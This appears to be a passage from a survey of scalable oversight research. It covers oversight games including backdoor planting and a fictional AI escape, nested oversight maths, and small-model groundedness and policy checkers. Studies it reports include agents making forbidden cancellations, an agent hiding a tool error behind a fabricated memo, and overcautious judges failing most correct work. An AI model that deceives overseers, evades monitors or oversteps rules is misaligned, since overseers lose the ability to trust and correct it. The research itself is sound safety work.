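The experiments so far show that a judge catches fewer errors as the generator gets stronger, but they don't estimate how likely oversight is to work at a given capability gap. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) set out to estimate a failure rate for oversight like those used in other dangerous industries. They cite American safety standards that allow one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft and one case of core damage per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor.

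Their method treats oversight as a game that either the overseer or the overseen model wins. The overseen model is told to defeat the overseer, whereas the generators in Zhou and colleagues' study were trying to give correct answers, so their results apply to a more hostile situation.

### Ratings from game results

Engels and colleagues had 14 language models play both roles against one another and recorded how often the overseer won in each pairing. The overseer was the stronger model in some pairings. They used these win rates to give each model two game ratings, one for each role, because a model that is good at catching deception may be poor at deceiving.

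The ratings follow the Elo system, which comes from chess. If G is the overseer's game rating and H is the overseen model's, then

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ [1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400)]

If the two ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 76% of the time if it is 200 points ahead, 91% if it is 400 ahead, and 9% if it is 400 behind. The win rate depends only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change it.

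Chess players' ratings change after each game, by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result comes from the Elo formula, and K sets the size of the adjustment. With this method, the final ratings depend on the order of the games. Engels and colleagues avoided this by finding the ratings that best fit all the win rates at once.

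They also measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how visitors to this public website write a prompt, compare two answers and vote before learning which models wrote them. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports that the Arena calculates its ratings from all the votes together, because Elo ratings updated after each vote proved too sensitive to the order of the votes. A gap of 400 points in this general rating means that voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time, excluding ties.

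### From general ability to skill at a game

Engels and colleagues expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some level g₁, a model can't play the game properly, and small improvements don't help. Above it, skill rises in a straight line. Beyond a higher level g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows. For a general rating g, with L and U as the lowest and highest game ratings, this gives

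- game rating = L, if g is at most g₁
- game rating = L + m × (g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
- game rating = U, if g is at least g₂

The slope m is (U − L) ÷ (g₂ − g₁). With a slope of 2, every 100 points of general rating add 200 points of game rating.

Engels and colleagues tested this on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and a player wins by reaching 21. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11 and 16. The models wrote programs that played the game against each other. The ratings showed a low plateau, a rise, and a high plateau once models had found the winning strategy. The fit was rougher among the weaker models, and the researchers thought flaws in the Arena ratings might be the reason.

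### The four oversight games

The main experiments used four games, with a line fitted for each role in each game.

| Game | The overseer's task | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Overseen model's rating as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help a group vote out a secret opponent | Rises, more steeply | Rises |
| Debate | Choose between two answers after hearing an argument for each | Rises | Flat |
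| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw planted in a program | Rises slowly | Rises steeply from a lower start |
| Wargames | Contain a fictional AI that is trying to escape | Rises | Mostly flat |

In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at getting the judge to choose wrongly. In the code game, by contrast, the overseen side gained more from general ability than the overseer did. It started at a disadvantage but would eventually overtake the overseer if both trends continued.

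The line for debate is flat partly because the same overseen model argues both sides, so a stronger model makes a better case for both the right answer and the wrong one. The pattern was similar on three of the four question sets, but on the fourth, the judges' ratings barely rose either. Each set had only 20 questions.

The steep line in the code game is less worrying than it looks, because it reflects stronger models' skill at programming rather than at concealment. More capable models were better at planting flaws that worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to get past the overseer than those from weaker models. Zhou and colleagues found instead that stronger generators' errors are harder to catch, possibly because those errors were honest mistakes rather than flaws planted on purpose.

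The code game also has no penalty for false alarms. As Engels and colleagues describe it, the overseer only inspects programs with a working planted flaw, so one that rejected every program would win every game. An overseer's rating therefore doesn't measure how often it would wrongly reject a program without a flaw.

In Wargames, a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates the game and decides who won. The flat line may therefore reflect what Gemini treats as a plausible story as much as the overseen models' ability. In an online summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers describe the overseen models as improving slowly, while in the paper they call the models' rating mostly constant. They also tried stricter rules meant to make the stronger models win more often, but these had little effect.

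The fitted lines have a consequence for anyone who wants to predict success from the gap alone. Suppose the overseer has general rating x and the overseen model is stronger by A points. If the lines have slopes m_G for overseers and m_H for overseen models, then

overseen model's lead in the game = constant + m_H × A + (m_H − m_G) × x

The last term is zero only if the slopes are equal. Otherwise, the same gap gives different chances of success at different levels of ability. In debate, m_H is about zero, so success depends only on the judge's ability, not on the gap. In the code game, both terms grow, and a fixed gap becomes more dangerous as both models improve.

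### Nested oversight

A weak overseer might be able to oversee a very strong model through a chain of intermediate models. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target. Using more steps makes each one easier because the capability gaps are smaller, but it also adds chances to fail because every step has to succeed.

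Engels and colleagues divide the gap into equal steps and multiply the chances of success. The calculation is simplest when both slopes are 1. Let A be the gap in general rating between the first overseer and the target, D the target's lead over the first overseer in game rating, and n the number of steps. The overseen model then leads by D − A + A ÷ n points at every step, so

chance that the whole chain succeeds = [1 + 10^((D − A + A ÷ n) ÷ 400)]^(−n)

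For a general gap of 400 points, the results depend heavily on D:

| Number of steps | Target leads by 400 in the game | Equal game ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

If the target leads the overseer by 400 Elo points, in a game that two equally able models would each win half the time, oversight in a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two equal steps raises the chance of success at each step to 24%, but both steps succeed only 6% of the time.

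If the game ratings are equal despite the 400-point gap in general ability, the game must favour the overseer. A direct check succeeds half the time. With an intermediate model, the overseer is 200 points ahead at each step and wins 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. Adding more steps lowers the success rate. With a 400-point gap in general ability, two steps succeed more often than one only when the target's lead in the game is below about 226 points.

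Nesting therefore helps only in games that already favour the overseer. Even when that advantage is overwhelming, the best number of steps is limited. With both slopes at 1, that number approaches A × ln(10) ÷ 400, which is about two for a gap of 400 points and nine for a gap of 1,500.

Counterintuitively, if D stays fixed, a larger general gap makes nested oversight easier. The target then needs more general ability to reach the same skill at the game, so the intermediate models are weaker opponents. This helps little in practice, because a more capable target usually has a higher game rating too.

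### The success rates at a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues used the fitted slopes to estimate success rates for their four games, choosing the number of steps, up to 20, that gave the best chance of success. At a general gap of 400 points, the estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for Wargames.

Debate appears to have an advantage mostly because it has only two possible answers. A judge that picks at random is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. The judge's success rate of 51.7% is barely better than chance. As the gap widens, success in debate levels off at about 50%, while according to the online summary, success is close to zero by a gap of about 1,000 points.

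No two models in the study were 400 points apart. Their general ratings ran from 1103, for the small Llama 3.2 3B, to 1377, for a version of ChatGPT, a gap of 274 points. In the code game, the strongest overseen models barely exceeded a 50% success rate even against the weakest overseers. The 10% estimate therefore describes a collapse in oversight that the study did not observe in any of its games.

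For that estimate, the researchers assumed that the lines continue without levelling off, although under their own theory skill eventually reaches a plateau. The forecast could be wrong in either direction, because an overseer can catch up as it becomes more capable if the overseen model's skill levels off first, but it falls further behind if its own skill levels off first.

The estimates are for how often the best chain would win this game if these lines continue. They don't give the accuracy of a judge marking ordinary answers, or the chance of losing control of a real system. The overseen models were only following instructions to misbehave. Engels and colleagues say that training models to misbehave would be more realistic, but many of the models they used were proprietary and couldn't be fine-tuned.

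### Whether the steps of a chain can be multiplied

Multiplying the chances of success assumes that the steps are independent. In the example with two steps at 76% each, the chain succeeds 58% of the time if the steps are independent, 76% if they always fail together, and 52% if they never fail together. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors either compound or shrink.

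A real chain would probably consist of successive models from one company, which tend to share mistakes. The fitted lines understate this problem because they come from pairings across several developers. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* warns that reviews that depend on one another can undermine oversight, and that a failure may carry over from one model to its successors.

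The calculation also treats a model as trustworthy once its overseer has won. But in the code game, a win can mean only that the overseer flagged one bad program. Flagging the program doesn't make the model that wrote it any safer or fit to oversee the next model. A further step, such as retraining, has to make the model trustworthy, and the games leave that step out. A chain's true chance of success also depends on the chance that this step works.

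*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a more general objection. A safety certificate applies to a system at one moment, and after the system changes, it acts for a time before anyone can certify it again, so a series of certificates, one per stage, does not add up to a lasting guarantee. The argument is about guarantees, so it doesn't rule out a chain that works most of the time, but it does mean that one successful check of each model is not enough if the models keep changing.

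The risk of at least one failure grows with each use of the chain. If each use fails with probability p, and any failure is permanent, the chance of avoiding failure over k uses is (1 − p)^k. With a chain that works 99% of the time, a failure is more likely than not within 69 uses. With the 58% success rate from the worked example, a failure is more likely than not within two.

### Whether general ability predicts skill at oversight

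The general rating may be the weakest part of the forecast. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Singh and colleagues found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on the Arena and published only the best. Engels and colleagues cite this work as a caution. The ratings also come from votes, and *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) notes that preference ratings reward answers that seem helpful and only weakly constrain whether they are correct. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) cites work in which a single Elo score gave too much weight to fluent style, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports that models with similar Arena ratings can have quite different skills. A 400-point gap between two models may therefore be partly a gap in style, which has little to do with how well either would catch the other's mistakes.

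Other experiments support separate ratings for each role but not a reliable link between those ratings and general ability. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, had ten models play 14,000 rounds of a smaller version of Mafia. A detective who knows the culprit tries to convince a villager, and the culprit denies it. They modelled the outcome as

log-odds that the culprit wins = v × (m − d)

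where m is the culprit's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. When they predicted combinations of models that they had left out of the fit, the squared error was 76.6% lower than if they had always predicted a 50% win rate. Role-specific skills can therefore predict new pairings.

But these skills did not match the models' general strength. As villagers, the lightweight Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time and the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6%, no better than chance. The formula was least accurate where it predicted the most wins for the culprit. Costa and Vicente explain that the formula is an approximation for small differences in skill, so it is least reliable at the large gaps that matter most for oversight.

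The slopes can also change from one game to a similar one. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) rated 18 models separately at deceiving and detecting, using 2,054 matches of another social deduction game. The frontier reasoning models were much better deceivers than the others but about equally good detectors. In Engels and colleagues' version of Mafia, the overseers gained more from general ability than the deceivers did. None of their 14 models was trained for long reasoning, so newer models may not lie on the same lines. The difference between the two results could also come from the games' rules, and neither experiment separates these explanations.

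Studies from 2026 bear on parts of this framework, though none repeats the four games with newer models. *Interactive Monitoring* (2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability, instead of chat ratings. Questioning by a monitor reduced how often an AI agent completed a side task it was not supposed to do, by an average of 13.3 percentage points when the monitor was the weaker model and 27.2 points when it was the stronger one. This fits the idea that a capability gap hurts oversight, and shows that weaker monitors can still help. However, the ranges of uncertainty overlap, and the monitors asked different questions at different rates, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the gap.

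*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) suggests that general ability matters less than knowing what to look for. Nine models checked whether an assistant's reply contained another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was plainly of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, but the models' balanced accuracy averaged only about 60%. Their accuracy had no detectable relationship to their general ability, though with nine models only a strong relationship would have shown up. Telling them to check whether the value suited the field raised the average to 83.8%, which suggests that most of the failure was not due to a lack of ability.

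The amount of reasoning an overseer does may matter too. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), five models supervised AI agents while they worked and could intervene before a mistake did damage. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, tied for first with Gemini 3.8 Flash. These two also wrote the most reasoning at each check, about six to nine times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. Five supervisors are too few to show that the extra reasoning caused the better results, but a general rating does not measure how much an overseer reasons at each check.

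Engels and colleagues found that more capable debate judges choose the right answer more often, but these judges also know more answers before the debate starts, so their higher accuracy may not come from the debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, separated the effect of debate from prior knowledge by recording each judge's answer before and after. With Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. In most settings, the AI judges showed no improvement comparable to that of human judges.

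*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) proposes a more direct way to predict success. In tests on code and logic problems, a critic helped a weaker judge when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Three of the five pairings met both conditions, and all three improved. Developers can measure both conditions for a pair of models before relying on that pair, without knowing how far apart the models are on a general scale.

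## Checking claims against sources and rules

A capability gap depends on the task, so one way to help an overseer is to give it an easier task. Suppose a strong model answers a question about how to take a medicine. The overseer needs to know some pharmacology to judge whether the answer is true, but it can judge whether the answer is grounded in the medicine's leaflet by comparing the two texts. The strong model may know far more about medicine than the overseer, but that matters much less when checking against the leaflet, because the leaflet supplies what the overseer doesn't know.

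The check is useful even when the generator has been given the source. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), a report on an automated fact-checker, leading models still add claims that the source doesn't support. The report also describes a rule that the Tenth Circuit, an American federal appeals court, proposed in September 2026, which would require a person to verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. People tire of such work and skip it, which is a reason to want a cheap model that can do it every time.

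### From an answer to a verdict

A typical checker splits the output into claims that each state one fact. For each claim, it finds the relevant passage in the source and decides whether that passage supports the claim. Then it combines these decisions into a score or a verdict.

Suppose a leaflet reads, "Take one tablet every six hours. Do not drink alcohol while taking this medicine." A user asks how to take the tablets, and the model answers, "Take one tablet every six hours, with food."

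| Statement | In the answer? | In the leaflet? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one tablet every six hours | Yes | Yes | Supported |
| Take it with food | Yes | No | Unsupported |
| Do not drink alcohol | No | Yes | Omitted |

Two scores summarise the table:

- precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer
- coverage = relevant source facts that the answer states ÷ all relevant source facts

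Both are 1 ÷ 2 here. The leaflet doesn't mention food, so the advice about food may be good. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) therefore labels such a claim "unverifiable" and keeps "contradicted" for claims that the source shows to be wrong, such as "One tablet every four hours".

Every step of this procedure can fail, starting with splitting the text into claims. *Wyvern* (2026), which describes a system for writing reports with citations, checks single claims instead of sentences because a source may support only part of a sentence, as in the answer above. But splitting can also lose meaning, for example by turning "the drug helps adults who exercise" into "the drug helps adults". Santillana compared the scores the same texts received when fixed rules picked out the claims and when a language model did. Across individual texts, the correlation between the two sets of scores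 was only 0.50. When two language models from different developers picked out the claims, the correlation was higher, at 0.82, but a text's score still depended partly on which model did the splitting.

The checker may also miss a passage that exists. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied this in tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated airline and retail customers and can change a company's database. In some runs, a small model had to confirm that the evidence allowed a change before the agent made it. The small model read only a digest of the last 20 messages, each cut to 800 characters. When one customer asked for a legitimate change to an order, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a message, so the small model never saw it and rejected the change five times. In another case, the digest left out the messages in which the customer proved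 their identity, and the small model rejected valid requests because the customer was "not authenticated". When a checker reports that nothing supports a claim, the report doesn't show whether the source lacks the fact or the checker missed it.

Deciding whether a passage supports a claim is mostly reading comprehension if the checker sets aside its own opinions. *ThinknCheck* (2026) prompted a model to use only the facts in the document when generating training data for a compact checker. Judges often fail to stick to the document, more because of their prior knowledge than because of poor reading.

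Combining the decisions on individual claims into one verdict is difficult for long answers. If a checker recognises 95% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, it will approve all 20 claims of a fully supported answer only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. Requiring every claim to pass would therefore reject most good long answers, while requiring only 95% to pass would let one dangerous claim through among 19 harmless ones. *GauntletScore* describes checking each part of a claim with more than one model and storing the answers and passages, so that a person can trace how a verdict was reached. The extra models help only as far as their mistakes differ, and they may not help much, since the nine judges together provided only about as much information as two.

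### Small models as checkers

*CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes an early case for using small models as checkers. In its system, a large model answers a question from five retrieved documents and cites the ones that support its answer. A smaller model then answers the same question using only the cited documents. If the two answers share enough wording, the system accepts the large model's answer. Otherwise, it keeps the statements that the small model's answer supports, fetches more documents and has the large model try again, up to four attempts in all.

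This makes it useful that small models memorize less. A large model can answer from memory and attach a citation that has little to do with the answer. A small model has memorized less, so it needs the documents, and if they don't contain the answer, it will probably give a different one. Hsu and colleagues tested this by giving models document sets that contained about 27%, 56% and 78% of the answers. Within a family of models, the smaller ones usually gained proportionally more from the sets that contained more of the answers.

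With a 13-billion-parameter model checking GPT-3.5 Turbo or Google's text-unicorn, average scores for the answers and their citations rose by roughly 1.5 to 7 percentage points across three sets of questions. The results for one set, with text-unicorn as the generator, show how little the checker's size mattered:

| Checker | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Tulu 2, 7 billion parameters | 26.7 |
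| Tulu 2, 13 billion parameters | 27.5 |
| Tulu 2, 70 billion parameters | 26.4 |
| text-unicorn itself | 27.2 |

The 13-billion-parameter model did better than the 70-billion one from the same family, but only by about a point. Some of the improvement came from the repeated attempts rather than the check. When Hsu and colleagues let the small model read everything the large model had read, the score was 25.6, so restricting it to the cited documents accounts for about two of the three points gained. The small model was a better overseer when it saw only the cited documents because its answer then tested the citations.

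The comparison of the two answers is crude. It counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, so two sentences that differ only in a date would count as agreeing. Hsu and colleagues also acknowledge that both models can make up the same false claim.

Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *CONSENS*, used an even smaller model and didn't ask it for a verdict at all. They measured how much the source changes the probability that a small model gives to the words of the answer. A word's perplexity is 1 divided by its probability, so it is high for a surprising word. With P_E as the answer's average perplexity without the source and P_C as its average perplexity with the source, their score simplifies to

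score = (P_E − P_C) ÷ (P_E + P_C)

The score approaches 1 if the source makes the answer much more likely and −1 if it makes the answer much less likely. It excludes function words such as "the" and words that already appear in the question. In one example, the question is what David Baker is known for, and the answer is that he is a biochemist and computational biologist. A text about an American scientist who designs proteins gives a score of 0.91, and a text about an English footballer with the same name gives −0.94.

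The first test checked whether the score separated answers written with the source from answers written without it. The second checked whether the score was lower when two crucial sentences were missing from a medical abstract, and the third whether it was lower when the relevant document was missing from a set of three. Each result is the chance that a randomly chosen grounded case scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrounded one, so guessing would give 0.5.

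| | Written with or without the source | Two sentences missing | Document missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, checking point by point | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

The 1-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter one, and overall it roughly matched a judge that used much more compute to list the answer's main points and look for each in the source. But the score shows only that the answer relies on the source, not that the source supports it. For example, a leaflet that forbids drinking alcohol with a medicine would probably still make the answer "drink alcohol with this medicine" more likely, because the answer takes its words from the leaflet.

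*Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (Abbes, Prato and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a narrower task: deciding whether a document contains enough information to answer a question. The models make this decision before any answer is written, so that a system can stop before the generator invents something. RoBERTa-large, a text classifier with 355 million parameters, was right 90.2% of the time on a standard test after training for the task. GPT-4o scored 95.5% without that training, so the classifier made more than twice as many mistakes. On questions about news articles, the best small classifier made over five times as many mistakes as GPT-4o. Abbes and colleagues used single documents and fairly direct questions, and they expect the gap might widen in more complex domains. Their method also doesn't detect when a document contradicts itself.

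In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues trained reward models to judge whole answers, using 4,000 pairs of answers to questions that came with sources. Reward models score answers so that other models can learn from the scores. In each test case, the model had to give the better of two answers the higher score, where "better" could mean more faithful to the source, more complete, more concise, or rightly declining to answer. Their 7-billion-parameter model chose correctly 70.0% of the time. The best existing reward model scored in the same way got 59.7%, though it had 27 billion parameters and 20 times as much training data. A 70-billion-parameter judge got 51.4%, but this figure isn't comparable because the judge had to be right with the answers in both orders, so guessing would have given it 25% instead of 50%. When Coman and colleagues left the sources out of the training, their 7-billion-parameter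 model fell to 52.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The four approaches judge different things:

| | What the small model reads | What its output indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | The question and the cited documents | Whether the cited documents lead to the same answer |
| Vankov and colleagues | The question, the answer and the source | Whether the answer relies on the source |
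| Abbes and colleagues | The question and the source | Whether the source can answer the question |
| Coman and colleagues | The question, the source and an answer | How good the answer is compared with another |

None of them tests whether a small model can judge if a text supports a claim. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) does, on 11 sets of claims, and its results are less favorable to small models without special training. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters averaged about 61 points, against 83 for the 405-billion version. The gap was smallest on the easiest set, at 86 points to 92, and was about 30 points on three others. But Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters averaged 81, almost as much as the Llama model more than ten times its size. Ability at this task seems to rise steeply among small models and then level off, which is encouraging for an overseer somewhat weaker than the model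 it checks, but less so for a tiny one. Training a small model for the task, as Abbes and Coman did, can make up some of the difference.

These results are only weak evidence of whether a checker would catch a strong generator's subtle misreading of a source. In the first test by Vankov and colleagues, the ungrounded answers came from a model that had never seen the source. A slight overstatement by a model that has read the source is much harder to notice.

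### When the judge does not believe the reference

The shortest possible source is a reference answer, a trusted answer that the judge compares with the generator's. It makes judging much easier by removing nearly all the difficulty. If the reference is "Paris" and the generator answers "It's Paris", the judge only has to see that they match. The judge's own knowledge of geography still affects its verdict, although it should make no difference.

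Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 judges to mark answers against whatever reference they had. Each question came with two answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. A judge that follows instructions should accept the second answer and reject the first after the swap. The task is trivial, and guessing would score 50%. These are the results for a set of science questions when the replacement was a random item of the same kind:

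| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with long reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Most often, the judges rejected an answer that plainly matched the reference they had just read. To find out why, Lee and colleagues also tried replacements that agreed with what each judge believed. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the procedure but didn't when it conflicted with their beliefs. They were also less likely to follow the reference on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, presumably because they were more confident about the unchanging ones.

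Some of this rejection of the reference answer is reasonable. A random replacement can be absurd, such as a person who never played football as the answer to a question about goalkeepers, and a human marker might also reject it. GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions fell to 49.8% with random replacements, but only to 77.1% with wrong but plausible ones. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced the loss of accuracy but didn't eliminate it. Asking it to reason step by step made the loss larger for random replacements and smaller for plausible ones, perhaps because reasoning made it more likely to reject an absurd reference. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 did far better, so the problem may be diminishing in newer judges.

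A reference is most useful to an overseer when it corrects a mistaken belief, but that is also when the overseer is more likely to ignore it. Weak judges have one advantage here because they have less knowledge and so fewer beliefs that a reference could contradict. Lee and colleagues found that making a judge larger didn't reliably reduce this failure, and in two model families the larger model was more vulnerable to it than the smallest. That fits Hsu's finding that small models rely more on the documents they are given.

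A more basic limitation of reference answers is that someone has to know the answer to write one, and overseers matter most when nobody knows it. A source document is easier to provide because it can exist before anyone asks the question.

### Supported answers that mislead

In the leaflet example, the generator could raise its precision from 50% to 100% by deleting the words "with food". The answer would then pass any check of its claims, and the user still wouldn't know about the alcohol.

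Santillana measured how much this matters in practice by having models explain strategic decisions in Formula One races. Races produce complete timing data, so a program can list every relevant fact about a decision, such as when a driver stopped and which tyres they changed to. This makes it possible to measure coverage exactly. In Portuguese, these were the results for the most precise of six leading models and for the one with the best combined score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage:

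| | Precision | Coverage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

In Portuguese, grok-4.3 was the most precise model but came last in the combined ranking. In English, its precision was almost the same, at 0.88, but it covered 84% of the facts and ranked first among the six models. A content filter had removed 71 of its English cases, so the two samples differ. Anyone who looked only at precision would have thought its Portuguese answers were as good as its English ones.

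Santillana also told five of the models to state every fact that the data supported. Their average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two improved.

Outside domains like this one, nobody has a complete list of the facts that an answer should contain. An overseer could write the list from the source, but knowing which facts are important takes some of the expertise that the source was meant to replace. Judges are also bad at noticing gaps, as the experiments with deleted reasoning steps showed. So even if the overseer checks every stated claim perfectly, the capability gap still limits its ability to catch omissions, unless it can get the missing context some other way, such as by asking for it.

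A generator could mislead this kind of overseer by citing selectively. Suppose five studies of a drug exist, and only one found that it works. The generator cites that study and reports it accurately. Under the method of Hsu and colleagues, a small model that reads only the cited study would reach the same conclusion and approve the answer. Reading only the cited study helps the model test citations, but prevents it from seeing what the generator left out. To catch the omission, an overseer would have to search for other sources itself or hear about the other four studies from an opponent with a reason to raise them, as in debates where only the debaters can read the article.

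The source can also be wrong, like the old almanac that gives the German capital as Bonn. A groundedness check relies on trust in the source instead of trust in the generator. This helps when the source is a statute, a company's database or a patient's record, because people already have other reasons to rely on those. It helps much less when the source is whatever a web search returned.

### Giving the judge a rulebook

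A judge can check whether a policy allows an action, much as it can check whether a source supports a claim. Im's tau2-bench study shows that giving a judge the policy can have no effect or do harm.

In one episode, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation that can't be cancelled under the policy. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. A judge that reads the transcript passes the episode. Im ran 2,160 episodes with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as agents. Two people labelled 120 of them and found 11 forbidden changes to the database and 55 episodes in which the agent had done everything right. Three models judged the 120 episodes from the full transcripts, with and without the policy document.

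| Judge | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule check without a model | 0 | 2 |

The policy hardly affected the two weaker judges, which passed nearly everything with or without it. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model much stronger than either agent, caught every forbidden change but also failed 73% of the correct episodes. Using it to block actions would have stopped most of the agents' correct work. Im didn't establish why this happened. A long policy may give a capable judge many minor things to object to, and the prompt didn't specify which of them should fail an episode. All three judges came from one developer and used the same basic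 prompt, so another prompt might give a better balance between catching violations and passing correct work.

People also found policy compliance hard to judge. The two labellers, Im and a colleague, at first agreed on it in only 65% of the episodes, and in 74% after they settled on a narrower definition. An overseer can't reliably judge compliance with a policy whose meaning is unclear to careful readers. In the main comparison, none of the automatic methods matched human labels of policy compliance as well as a rule that calls every episode compliant.

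The rule check in the last row of the table compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether a change took place. It had an unfair advantage, because the benchmark's answer key showed whether a change was called for. Im suggests that a company could write down in advance which types of request should lead to a change. But a cancellation may be allowed for one fare and not for another, so the type of request won't always determine whether a change is right. The check also doesn't test whether a change was made correctly. Of the 53 episodes in which the labellers found that the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database, the rule check caught 24 and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, because most of the errors that the rule check missed were changes with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

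Comparing two facts caught every forbidden change, while judges that read the whole conversation either missed more than half of them or also failed most of the good episodes. But someone had already done the hard part of the judgment by deciding whether the task called for a change.

### Letting a solver decide

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to more complicated rules in *FORMALJUDGE*. They argue that models are fairly reliable at answering small factual questions but unreliable at combining many answers into a verdict. Their system, FormalJudge, therefore uses a language model only for the small questions and combines the answers with software that can't make a logical mistake.

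The system works in four stages. First, a language model breaks the user's request into small, checkable facts. The system then checks each fact against the record of the agent's actions, reading structured data directly where possible and asking a language model otherwise. Next, it writes the requirements as formulas in Dafny, a programming language for proving that programs meet their specifications. Finally, Z3, a solver for logical formulas, determines whether the requirements are met.

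In the example that Zhou, Sheng and colleagues use, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and says that if they fly, the hotel must start on the day they arrive. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The system extracts the costs and dates and checks two formulas:

- total cost ≤ budget, or 750 ≤ 800, which holds
- if there is a flight, check-in date ≥ arrival date, or 15 March ≥ 16 March, which fails

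The verdict is that the booking breaks the user's rules. A judge reading the whole record could easily overlook a difference of one day.

The example also happens to show that the solver can't guarantee that the formula matches the user's request. The user asked for a hotel booking that starts on the day of arrival, but the formula accepts any later day as well. Z3 would correctly prove that a booking from 18 March satisfies the formula, even though that booking would leave the traveller without a hotel for the first two nights.

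The most relevant experiment for weak overseers tested whether small models could detect deception by larger ones. Agents built on Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters had to read a file and use its contents. In half of the runs, the researchers sabotaged the file-reading tools, so the agent could either admit that it had failed or invent an answer. One agent, asked to summarise a briefing on media ethics, received an error message instead of the file and wrote a detailed memo on the briefing's "ethical dilemmas" without mentioning the error.

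Ordinary judges from the same model family had an accuracy of about 78–85% for the smallest agents and 62–71% for the largest, the familiar decline as agents get stronger. FormalJudge's accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, and was above 90% even when the 7-billion-parameter model judged the 72-billion-parameter agents. A small model can tell whether a tool returned an error about as well when a large model used the tool as when a small one did.

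The small model had a lot of help, however. For this test, the researchers had fixed the 15 yes-or-no questions and the formulas in advance. One formula reads, in words:

deceptive = a tool failed, and the agent gave a substantive answer, and it did not disclose the problem

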